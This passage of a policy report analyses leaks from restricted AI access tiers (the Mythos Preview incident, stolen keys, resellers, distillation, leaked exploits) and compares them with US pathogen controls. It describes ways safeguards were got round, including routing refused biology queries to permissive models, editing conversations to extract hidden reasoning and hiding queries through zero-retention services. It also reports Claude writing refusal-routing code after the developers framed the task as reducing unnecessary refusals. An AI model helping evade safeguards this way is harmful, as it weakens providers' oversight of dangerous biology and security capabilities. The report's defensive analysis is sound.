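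| Skills, through distillation | The provider's checks on accounts and traffic | Indefinitely | No, though newer models will overtake the copy |

Theft of the model's weights would be the worst kind of leak, because the thief could run the model with no safeguards or logs. Vetted users of Mythos can't leak the weights, because they only send prompts to a server and get answers back. A thief would have to get into Anthropic's systems or those of a company that runs the model for it. No theft of a restricted model's weights seems to have become public.

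In February 2023, Meta sent the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied and passed a check. Within about two weeks, someone had posted them online for anyone to download. Meta got some copies taken down, but it had no way to recall the rest.

### The Mythos Preview incident

The best-known leak from a restricted AI tier involved Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model regularly since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it and opened the tier. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* describes the forum as a Discord channel for people who collect information about unreleased AI models.

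One member of the group that gained unauthorized access to Claude Mythos worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'* reports that this person had permission to use them for that work. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), the group found Mythos by combining the contractor's login with details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training startup.

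The group reportedly described itself as curious. Tom's Hardware reports that the group's members gave the model simple tasks, such as building websites, and no cybersecurity prompts. They reportedly avoided offensive tasks so that they wouldn't be noticed, so this may not have been pure restraint.

Bloomberg based its story on one unnamed person and on documents. It also saw screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence that the group could use the model in April. But a demonstration can't establish when they first got in or what they had done before. Those details come mostly from the unnamed person, who also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models.

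Anthropic told Euronews that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no evidence that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. It did not confirm the date, how many people were involved or what they did.

Two days after the story came out, the group still had access, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which relied on Bloomberg's reporting. Anthropic does not seem to have since published the results of its investigation or the date it cut the group off. In September it reported finding no malicious activity on its Mythos models. That fits the group's account but doesn't confirm it, since a report on malicious use would probably leave out hobbyists building websites.

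If Bloomberg's account is right, stricter vetting of the Glasswing partners would not have prevented the leak, because it came through a supplier. Evaluators often need a model before anyone else, and their staff and security need the same checks as a partner's. The leak also made the tier look less fair. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) noted that the hobbyists had access before the US government's cyber defense agency.

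Jake Williams, a security expert quoted in IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), argued that if Mythos were as dangerous as Anthropic implied, it would be "wildly irresponsible" not to have excellent detection. He concluded that the company was probably restricting the model because it lacked computing capacity. Anthropic has not said whether it noticed the unauthorized users before Bloomberg asked. If it didn't, Williams's criticism of its monitoring is fair. His conclusion about its motives is weaker, because a company can believe that a model is dangerous and still guard it badly.

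David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord forum could get in, China already had. He offered no evidence, and none has come out since. But he is right that a spy agency would be harder to spot than hobbyists who gave a journalist a demonstration, so the known cases probably overrepresent people who talk about their access.

### Stolen keys

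Most theft of AI access is ordinary crime. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), by Google's threat analysts and its security company Mandiant, describes underground markets for AI logins and reports that victims have faced fraudulent bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that some victims' charges passed $100,000 in a single day. The security firm Bitsight found criminals selling an autonomous hacking tool that runs on stolen API keys, according to *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026).

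A criminal can sell a stolen key, use it for free computing, and make their own activity look like the owner's. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, includes examples of all three. Affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organizations, including a French retail chain. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media entirely on stolen keys, switching between them to blend in with their owners' traffic.

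These attackers used Anthropic's ordinary models, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. A key from a vetted account would be more valuable because some of the safeguards that hinder attackers would be off.

At least one criminal group has tried to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The group's Russian-speaking members had previously broken into hotel booking and financial technology platforms. They tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into giving up its keys, then tried similar attacks on about 30 AI companies in four days. They tried more than a dozen routes to the unreleased model and all of them failed. Anthropic says they never got into its own systems.

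Like the hobbyists in the Discord group, these professional criminals targeted the companies around Anthropic. Reportedly, only the hobbyists succeeded, and the most obvious difference is that they knew someone who already had a login.

### Resold accounts

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, so resellers set up accounts elsewhere and rent out access. Some of these resellers are frauds. One group sold cheap access to a different model under the name Claude, and used its software to steal customers' own Anthropic logins to sell to other resellers.

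Some platforms that hide their users' locations have customers doing serious work. In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to study changes that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity better. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions. The platform routed its traffic through the United States to hide where its users were.

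Anthropic banned the accounts, and the operator returned within days. The platform's developers then changed it so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models from other companies. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developers had described the work as reducing unnecessary refusals.

Another reseller had more than a dozen customers. One of them used Opus 5, a public model, to draft a complete grant application in about an hour on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, disable the immune system. The classifiers allowed the request because its stated aim was to weaken the virus. Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm.

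Anthropic concludes from its biology cases that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programs for trusted users. The cases support part of this, since a classifier can't reliably determine a virologist's intent and a ban doesn't stop someone who can open a new account the next day. But none of the resellers in these cases had a vetted account to sell, so the cases provide little evidence about whether vetted accounts would be harder to resell.

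The platform hid its users' questions by sending them through a service with zero data retention, under which Anthropic keeps no record of the content. Its users continued to reach Claude through such services after the ban. Anthropic lets some members of its Cyber Verification Program keep the same exemption for internal work, so questions asked in a restricted tier could be hidden from it in the same way.

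### Distillation

Distillation is the largest of these channels by volume. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude: over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, so banning them one at a time achieved little. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

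In a letter dated 10 June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of a larger campaign. A Reuters story carried by Euronext gives the totals as almost 25,000 accounts and more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters. Anthropic's September report has later figures for Alibaba and four other companies. The daily averages are that report's totals divided by the number of days.

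| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million | Over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 | Not given |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 | 273 in one ten-day campaign |
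| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 | Over 1,500 |

The two Alibaba totals cover periods that overlap by about five weeks, so they shouldn't be added together. The daily average rose from about 640,000 exchanges in the first period to 1.6 million in the second, either because Alibaba conducted more exchanges or because Anthropic detected more of them.

The companies mostly wanted the step-by-step reasoning Claude does before it answers, because that makes good training material. Moonshot also passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and showed the customers Claude's answers as if its own model, Kimi, had written them.

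Anthropic is the source for all these numbers, and it has an interest in them because it competes with these companies and wants the US government to act against them. Osmonbekov (2026) points out that current export controls don't cover unauthorized distillation at scale. Anthropic's attributions are fairly detailed, though. In February, for example, it traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers at the company.

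The reported campaigns all targeted models that anyone can sign up for, not restricted tiers, and Anthropic had seen no attempts on Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. The closest thing to an exception is the February report's listing of "security research programs" among the routes most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. That report came out before Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program existed, and Anthropic gave no numbers.

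Distilling public models can still shorten a restricted tier's lead. Anthropic says its research found that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or cybersecurity even when the exchanges it was trained on contain little about either subject, because general reasoning helps with almost everything. It did not publish the measurements in the September report. If the finding is right, a provider can't protect its restricted capabilities just by blocking questions about them.

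Blocking has some effect, however. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills but gave up because the safeguards kept spoiling the results. Its staff moved to Opus 4.6 and another American company's top model, explicitly because they thought the safeguards there were weaker. Zhipu still got much of what it wanted from a competitor.

### Exploits and unpatched flaws

A vetted user can also leak a capability without sharing a login. Suppose a penetration tester with Red Team Access uses Mythos to write an exploit for a client's firewall and emails it to a colleague, whose laptop is then stolen. The thief can attack any company that uses the same firewall without using the model. Anthropic would see nothing wrong in its logs, because the tester's request was legitimate. A vetted account may also get some answers that its safeguards were supposed to block.

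In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA), including EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Windows. A month later, the WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals. The people behind WannaCry did not need the NSA's staff or methods to use the exploit. Microsoft had released a patch two months before the attack, but many organizations had not installed it.

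AI makes it easier to build up a stock of exploits. Anthropic investigated a group in Changsha, China, that included two undergraduates and had Claude searching for flaws around the clock. One part of the operation found more than a dozen possible new flaws in network equipment in a single month. The group used ordinary Claude models, so this was not a leak from a restricted tier. But it shows the limits of a ban, since Anthropic closed the accounts and the group presumably still has its exploits.

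Checking applicants' track records offers little protection against people who sell what they find. One attacker linked to ShinyHunters claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had broken into and extorted. Anthropic's lowest restricted tier is open to bug bounty hunters, and if the claim is true, a list of this attacker's past bounties would not have revealed the extortion.

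The best remedy for leaked outputs is to quickly patch the flaws they exploit, which makes them useless. A provider can also ask vetted users to report flaws within a fixed time, keep exploits on machines their employer controls, and delete the exploits when a job is finished. These rules are hard to enforce from outside, and deleting exploits makes it slower to check later whether a fix still works.

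### What each defense stops and what it costs

| Defense | What it stops | What it misses | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger logins and short-lived keys | Thieves with a stolen password or an old key | Malware still on the owner's computer, and owners who share access willingly | Extra steps, and automated jobs that need regular upkeep |
| A separate account for each named person | Casual sharing within a team | Someone who runs prompts for a friend | The provider learns who asked what |
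| Logging and monitoring | Unusual volumes, locations or requests | Quiet use that looks normal | A record of sensitive work that a spy could steal or a court could demand |
| Limits on resale | Services that pass on raw access | Clients who pass on a finished product | Small organizations lose a cheap way to get help |
| Revocation | Further use of the model | Anything that is already out | The owner of a stolen key loses access too, perhaps during an emergency |
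| Hiding the model's reasoning | Some distillation | Distillation from the final answers | Users can't check how the model reached a conclusion |

Anthropic's weekly key changes for vetted accounts would have helped in some of these cases. The ShinyHunters affiliates used one key for three weeks, which would have stopped working within seven days under that rule. But some thieves install malware that stays on the victim's computer and sends them each new key or login. The Hacker News' *Infostealer Logs Expose Replayable AI Tokens That Can Bypass MFA* (2026) describes how a thief can also skip the second login step by copying the token that a browser stores to keep someone logged in. That is a good reason to require managed devices as well as good passwords, although a freelancer with one laptop will find it harder to comply than a bank.

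In the Mythos Preview case, a system that flags dangerous prompts would have missed the users because they were building websites. A system that flags a contractor's login being used by several people in different places might have caught them on the first day without reading their prompts. Providers could therefore keep records of who connects and from where, even for customers who won't let them store content. This intrudes less on privacy than storing content does, but it still matters to a company that doesn't want anyone to know which of its staff work on security.

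To stop resellers and distillers, Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to a single organization and ban them together. It can also require an identity check when an account appears to be reselling access or operating from a country Anthropic doesn't serve. These checks will stop some people, but the Russian-speaking group that wanted the unreleased model had already used automation to get through identity checks on other websites.

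Anthropic's newer measures against distillation also inconvenience honest developers. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. Since Fable 5.1, developers with new accounts can't edit the part of a conversation that led to that reasoning, because attackers used such edits to make Claude reveal the reasoning. Developers who edit conversations for ordinary reasons, such as correcting a mistake in their instructions, now have to find another way.

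### How long a restricted tier keeps its lead

All of this effort helps only until outsiders can get the same capability from an open model, which in cybersecurity takes roughly four to seven months by AISI's measurements.

Suppose the lag is 200 days. If someone stole a model's weights and published them on day 14, everyone would get the capability 186 days early. If a few people got a login on launch day and the provider closed it on day 14, they would have had the capability for 14 days. The Mythos Preview incident was probably closer to the second case, although nobody outside Anthropic knows when it ended. A leaked exploit can last longer than either, because many open-source flaws go unpatched for months.

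Mythos Preview came out in April, so if the measured lag held, open models would have matched it on tests like AISI's between August and November 2026, or later if April's unusually large jump is harder to repeat. The tier is still useful because Anthropic has since added stronger models to it. But each capability needs its own review, because restricting something that open models can already do mostly inconveniences people who follow the rules. Anthropic decided in September to let the public search for vulnerabilities, about five months after Mythos Preview, which was roughly the right time given the lag.

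There is a reasonable argument for waiting a little longer than the tests suggest, because an open model can match a closed one on a benchmark and still be less reliable in a real attack. The largest open models also need expensive hardware. Criminals kept stealing Claude keys over the summer, while GLM-5.2 was free to download. This is only weak evidence that they preferred Claude, since a stolen key also gives them free computing under someone else's name. Better evidence comes from the group that tried a dozen ways to reach an unreleased model when it already had stolen keys for the ordinary models.

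The lag also depends partly on distillation. Zhipu makes GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, the open models behind the most recent estimates of the lag. It was copying Claude's reasoning in June, and it ran its campaign to copy American models' cybersecurity skills shortly before it released GLM-5.3. Some of what looks like independent progress may therefore be copying. Anthropic argued in February that Chinese companies' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but it has not estimated how much slower the companies would advance without those capabilities.

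If distillation has a large effect, stopping it would lengthen the lead of every restricted tier. Stricter vetting of security researchers would do little to stop it, because the known distillers used ordinary accounts.

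## What restrictions on dangerous biology did to science and security

Most of today's AI access programs are less than a year old, so nobody can yet measure how they affect a field of research or how often insiders abuse their access. Restrictions on biology have a longer record. The United States has controlled shipments of dangerous pathogens since 1997 and restricted who may handle them since 2003.

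### The Select Agent Program

In May 1995 an Ohio man named Larry Wayne Harris phoned a laboratory supplier and ordered three vials of plague bacteria. He had trained in microbiology and was linked to Aryan Nations, a white supremacist group. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?*, recounts that Harris had faxed the supplier a forged letterhead presenting his home as a laboratory. The supplier's staff became suspicious only when he called to complain about the delivery and described his planned experiments. Police found the vials unopened in the glove compartment of his car. No law stopped a private citizen from owning plague bacteria, so Harris pleaded guilty to wire fraud instead.

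Congress passed a law the next year that led to rules requiring laboratories to register before shipping or receiving certain pathogens. The rules did not cover possession. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the FBI asked for a list of every laboratory with anthrax, but officials could name only those that had sent or received it since April 1997. New laws in 2001 and 2002 extended the controls to possession and to individuals.

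The health and agriculture departments now run the Federal Select Agent Program together. "Select agents" are the pathogens and toxins on its list, such as Ebola virus, anthrax bacteria and ricin. A laboratory that wants to keep one must register, describe its work and pass an inspection. Everyone who will have access needs an FBI records check. The law excludes people with any of the following:

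- a conviction or pending charge for a crime that carries more than a year in prison, or a warrant they are fleeing;
- unlawful drug use;
- unlawful presence in the United States;
- an official finding of mental incapacity, or a commitment to a mental institution;
- citizenship of a country that the US lists as a sponsor of terrorism, unless they are permanent residents;
- a dishonorable discharge from the armed forces.

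The government can also refuse someone whom law enforcement or intelligence agencies reasonably suspect of terrorism or of working for a foreign power.

These criteria are public, and officials can apply them consistently. But most of them are poor predictors of whether someone would misuse a pathogen. For example, they exclude a microbiologist convicted of tax fraud just as they exclude one convicted of assault.

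At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report. The program granted 4,210 new or renewed approvals that year and refused 18 people, or about 0.4% of the total. Seven of the 18 were in the country unlawfully and six had criminal convictions. None was refused because of nationality. Four people appealed and all four lost. Under rules this rigid, an appeal can do little except show that the record is wrong, so these losses don't necessarily mean the appeals process is bad.

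Institutions seem to have a harder time getting approved than individuals. Of the 15 applications for new registrations under review in 2024, 12 had been submitted in earlier years, including two in 2019. The tier has also shrunk. Morse reports that it had more than 400 facilities and 13,171 people at the end of 2012. In 2024 it had 230 facilities. The three facilities that left that year said they no longer needed the pathogens, possibly because their research had changed or because the rules had made it too expensive.

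The program's record shows few leaks, but it includes only missing material that a laboratory noticed. Bacteria multiply, so an insider could take a tiny sample and leave the inventory unchanged. In 2024, laboratories reported no thefts and nine losses. Eight losses were bookkeeping problems, and the laboratory recovered the missing material in the ninth. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories also reported no thefts, and the only confirmed loss was a shipment that the FBI concluded a courier's facility had destroyed.

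### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone mailed at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to two US senators and several news organizations. At least 22 people fell ill and five of them died.

The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) argues that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the US Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland. Investigators used genetic tests to trace the spores to a flask that Ivins had created and maintained. They also cited his unusual hours in the laboratory just before each mailing, and said they had ruled out everyone else with access to the flask. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment, so the case never went to trial.

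The FBI had earlier focused on the wrong person, Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the same institute. Its interest in him became public in August 2002. Agents eventually excluded him because he had never had access to the rooms where Ivins kept the flask. The government paid Hatfill a settlement worth about $5.8 million.

At the FBI's request, the National Research Council reviewed the science. It reported in 2011 that the genetic results were consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it, because some of the shared mutations might have arisen independently. The powder couldn't have come straight from the flask, so someone would have had to grow more spores first. The council found no scientific basis for estimating how much time or skill this took. It did not assess the rest of the FBI's evidence or say whether Ivins was guilty.

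So Ivins was probably the sender, but nobody has proved it. We can be much more certain that the spores originally came from a laboratory. They belonged to the Ames strain, which scientists isolated from a dead cow in Texas in 1981 and later shared with laboratories around the world. Nobody has recorded another natural outbreak of it. Even if the FBI had the wrong man, the anthrax almost certainly leaked from the people and institutions with legitimate access.

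Better vetting might have kept Ivins out. A panel led by the psychiatrist Gregory Saathoff concluded that Ivins's psychiatric history "would have disqualified him from a 'secret'-level security clearance" if officials had known about it (CBS News, 2011). Saathoff had been a consultant to the FBI during the investigation, so he was not a complete outsider (ABC News, 2011).

The records check that Congress introduced after the attacks evidently did not exclude Ivins. According to a news report posted by Rutgers New Jersey Medical School, he lost his laboratory access only in November 2007, after the FBI had searched his home. The government has since required laboratories that handle the most dangerous agents to assess people's suitability both before and after giving them access, and to train staff to report suspicious behavior.

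These rules address the insider problem better than a criminal record check does, but they can be unfair. Many scientists have taken antidepressants, and almost none of them will attack anyone. If a laboratory treated a prescription as a warning sign, it would exclude many honest people and give others a reason to avoid doctors.

### What happened to anthrax and Ebola research

After 2002, many scientists feared that the new rules would drive people out of the field. Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues tested this in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (2010) by analyzing published papers on anthrax and Ebola. They compared these with papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium that the rules don't cover. They counted papers, authors and new authors each year, and looked at which organizations published together.

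Most of the fears about the restrictions turned out to be wrong. After 2002, the number of papers grew, new authors entered the field, and more organizations worked together. Research did not become concentrated in a few privileged institutions. International collaboration grew for Ebola but shrank for anthrax research that didn't involve live, virulent bacteria. Author turnover was also higher than in *Klebsiella* research.

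The worrying result was about money. Morse gives the number of papers per million dollars of research funding, from which the rise in cost per paper follows:

| Organism | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not restricted) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

*Klebsiella* papers also became more expensive, so the rules can't have caused the whole increase. Relative to *Klebsiella*, the cost per paper rose by a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola.

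Even these adjusted figures probably overstate the effect of the rules. The government sharply increased biodefense funding after the letters, and such increases tend to pay for buildings and new staff long before they produce papers. The comparison with *Klebsiella* research can't correct for this, because that field had no similar increase. Morse adds that the study did not account for changes in the type of research or the rising cost of animal experiments. Testing a vaccine on monkeys, for example, costs far more per paper than studying a gene.

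The same laws applied to both restricted organisms, so the gap between them also suggests that something besides the rules contributed. The letters may have made anthrax the bigger funding priority, or Ebola laboratories may already have had such tight security that the new rules required fewer changes. The title of The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* therefore overstates the evidence, although the rules clearly burdened researchers. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, about 40% of select agent researchers said they had used research money to pay for security upgrades, and more than 20% said the rules were affecting their collaborations.

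Counting papers also can't reveal research that never happened. Some well-known scientists publicly gave up working with select agents, and some curators reportedly destroyed their collections instead of registering them. Nobody knows how much material was lost this way.

Yet the scientists who work under these rules mostly accept them. In a later survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents, and they rated the FBI check as the most effective part of the rules. Many also worried that an accidental violation would ruin their careers. The survey probably reached mainly scientists who had stayed in the field, which would bias the results toward acceptance.

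### Indonesia's viruses

Restrictions on pathogens can also seem unfair to the countries that supply them. For decades, countries sent flu samples to a network of laboratories that the World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates. The laboratories used them to track the virus and passed suitable strains to vaccine manufacturers. By early 2007 Indonesia had more human deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country. It then learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain without asking. Indonesians probably could not have afforded or obtained that vaccine in a pandemic.

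Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, stopped sending virus samples. Her critics pointed out that this endangered everyone, Indonesians included, because the network could no longer track how the virus was changing in the country where it was killing the most people. But her complaint about distribution was hard to answer, because Indonesia was supplying the samples used to make vaccines that rich countries had already reserved.

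After four years of negotiation, WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011. Countries agreed to share flu viruses with pandemic potential. In return, a vaccine manufacturer that receives samples signs a contract and chooses from a list of commitments, such as donating at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine to WHO or reserving that share for WHO at an affordable price. Companies that use the sharing network also pay a yearly contribution toward preparedness, originally $28 million in total.

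This restored sample sharing, but no flu pandemic has since tested whether manufacturers would keep their promises while their own governments were demanding vaccine. The framework also left the status of genetic sequences unsettled, even though a company can sometimes make a vaccine from a sequence without receiving the virus. When WHO's members adopted a broader pandemic agreement in May 2025, they again postponed the detailed terms for sharing pathogens and benefits.

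### The bird flu papers

A few months after the flu framework was adopted, another dispute arose over H5N1, this time about sharing knowledge. Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each made a version of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. It rarely passed from one person to another, but the research suggested that this could change.

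In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended a form of tiered access. *Science* and *Nature* would publish the conclusions without the methods, and scientists with a legitimate need would receive the full papers. The journals were willing to consider this if the government set up a system for sharing the full papers.

Nobody managed to share the methods in the flu papers with only the scientists who needed them. No organization had the authority to decide across borders which scientists qualified, hold the papers and punish anyone who passed them on. Flu laboratories in dozens of countries had a good claim to the details, because they could use them to look for dangerous changes in wild viruses. With that many recipients, the methods would probably have leaked. Withholding the methods could also have brought them under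 American export controls, which exempt published research, and freedom-of-information law could have forced the government to release its own copies. The work was also no longer fully secret, since reviewers had read the papers and Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta.

Restricting access also raised an awkward question of fairness. Fouchier had started with a virus from Indonesia. A system run by Americans might have kept Indonesian scientists from reading about research on their own country's virus, less than a year after WHO's members had settled the dispute over samples.

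In February 2012 a WHO meeting concluded that publishing the papers in full after a delay would be better than publishing them in part. In March the advisory board changed its advice after reviewing revised versions, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The revisions made the risks clearer, including that the ferrets infected through the air had not died. Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, complained that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce this result. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

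No attack using the papers is publicly known. That is weak evidence that publication was safe, because few people have the skill to use such methods and even fewer would want to.

### American policy in 2025 and 2026

On the day the board met to reconsider, the US government issued its first policy on overseeing the dual-use research it funds. The policy covered 15 agents and seven kinds of experiment. From 2014 to 2017, the government paused funding for some research that could make flu and certain coronaviruses more dangerous. A broader policy, written in 2024, was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to replace it and to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful in certain ways.

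The National Institutes of Health (NIH) then reviewed its grants. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that 40 projects remained suspended in September 2026. About half of them concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is usually treatable. Trump had asked for a new policy within 120 days, but it took more than 14 months.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, drops the list of agents and covers any pathogen. It bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment, or bringing back an extinct one. Research that only might produce such an outcome can go ahead if a new independent board finds that it falls outside the ban. The policy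 also bans funding for research in "countries of concern", or abroad by institutions or people of concern.

A scientist must state in writing whether a project falls into either category. Someone who gets this wrong can lose their funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. Many scientists will presumably flag too much or choose a safer subject, because flagging a harmless project delays them by only a few months, while failing to flag a risky one could lose them their laboratory.

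According to Huxiu, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks the U.S. policy on high-risk life sciences research could prove too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks it is intended to discourage all infectious disease research. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director defended it as the first explicit prohibition on research that could endanger American lives.

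Dropping the list has an advantage, because a fixed list can't include a pathogen that nobody has made yet. But it removes the certainty that made the select agent rules tolerable. A scientist can look up whether Ebola is on a list, but deciding what counts as "significant negative societal consequences" takes judgment. As procedural protections, the policy requires the board to name its members, aim to finish reviews within 90 days and report publicly each year. It sets out no appeal for a scientist whose project the board rejects.

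Agencies had 120 days, until 17 November, to issue detailed guidance to research institutions. The suspensions continue until the guidance and the new reviews are in place. The select agent rules are unchanged. Private laboratories without federal funding are mostly outside the policy, and the government acknowledges that it would need a new law to stop them.

The policy also does not restrict most AI work. A scientist may use a model to design a new virus unless a country, institution or person of concern is involved. Using federal money to make a virus that might be dangerous requires a review first. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the White House will convene a group to monitor AI in biology instead of banning funding for it. For now, limits on the design stage come mainly from AI companies' own access programs.

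### Vials, papers and logins

The history of restrictions on dangerous biology is most relevant to AI where it concerns people. If Ivins was guilty, his case was like A. Q. Khan's, and an AI company that checked his job and skills would have approved him too.

The biology precedent is less relevant to how dangerous AI capabilities spread. A pathogen is kept in a particular freezer, so an inspector can visit and the government can approve each shipment, as it did 231 times in 2024. Growing more of a pathogen takes equipment and skill, while an exploit is a file that anyone can copy in a second. Pathogens are becoming somewhat harder to control as laboratories get better at making viruses from genetic sequences. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* points out that the select agent rules cover synthetic viral material only when it amounts to a whole genome, which leaves out shorter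 dangerous sequences.

An AI company can monitor how its model is used and close an account the same day, but no one can monitor or cut off the use of a vial that has left the building or a method that a scientist has read. The plan to restrict the bird flu papers failed partly because nobody could run it, whereas an AI company already has the logins and the authority to refuse customers. A model's answers are more like the papers, because the company can't take them back either.

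Delays also matter more in AI than in biology. Smallpox will be as dangerous in ten years as it is now, so a registration that takes five years is frustrating but may still be useful when it is granted. In AI, open models would probably have caught up with the restricted model long before five years had passed.

Indonesia had bargaining power because it could withhold samples that the rest of the world needed, and that power doesn't carry over easily to AI access. A freelance security tester who can't get Red Team Access has nothing comparable to withhold from Anthropic. Open-source maintainers have a little more leverage, because companies need them to fix the flaws that AI finds, but refusing would mostly hurt their own users.

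The institutions also differ. About 78% of the laboratories in the Select Agent Program belong to universities or to federal, state or local governments, and many scientists commented on the original rules before they took effect. AI companies wrote most of their criteria themselves and can change them overnight. They can therefore correct a bad rule faster, but the people affected have less say in it.

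The Select Agent Program also publishes yearly totals that Anthropic leaves out, including refusals, the reasons for them and successful appeals. There is no sign that publishing these totals has helped a terrorist obtain anthrax.

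## Whether larger or less fair tiers leak more

The Select Agent Program shrank by about a third between 2012 and 2024. That left fewer people who could steal a pathogen, but thefts are so rare that yearly counts can't show whether the reduction improved safety. Restricted AI tiers are newer and less data about them is published, so a simple model is the best place to start.

If leaks are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is again 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, but *N* now counts people instead of organizations. The table uses an invented *p* of 0.0005, or one in 2,000, for each person's yearly chance of causing a leak.

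| People in the tier | Chance of at least one leak in a year | Expected leaks per year | Average share of a six-month lead that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10% | 0.1 | 98% |
| 2,000 | 63% | 1 | 79% |
| 20,000 | Over 99.9% | 10 | 20% |

The chance of at least one leak can't go above 100%, so it is of little use for comparing large tiers. The expected number of leaks, *N* × *p*, is a better measure because it keeps growing with the tier. For example, the 5,000 or so people who could fill the former Glasswing members' seats in Specialized Access would cause two or three leaks a year on average at this *p*.

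The last column assumes that open models catch up after six months and that the first leak gives the capability to everyone. If leaks happen at random at an average rate of λ a year, a tier keeps on average (1 − e^(−λ*T*)) / (λ*T*) of a lead of *T* years. A tier of 2,000 people will probably leak within a year, but on average it still keeps almost four-fifths of its six-month lead. This estimate is pessimistic, because most leaks from a tier would give a few people temporary access or reveal a single exploit.

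### Shared passwords and suppliers

In practice, leaks are not independent. If 20 colleagues share a password, any one of them can leak it and compromise access for all 20. The provider will also struggle to find out who leaked it, and has to lock out the whole team to stop the leak.

Suppliers add a risk that doesn't depend on the number of members. Suppose a contractor that serves the whole tier has a 5% chance of leaking each year. In a tier of 200 members, the contractor would raise the chance of at least one leak from 10% to 14%. Cutting the tier to 20 members would reduce it to 6%, but no cut could bring it below 5%.

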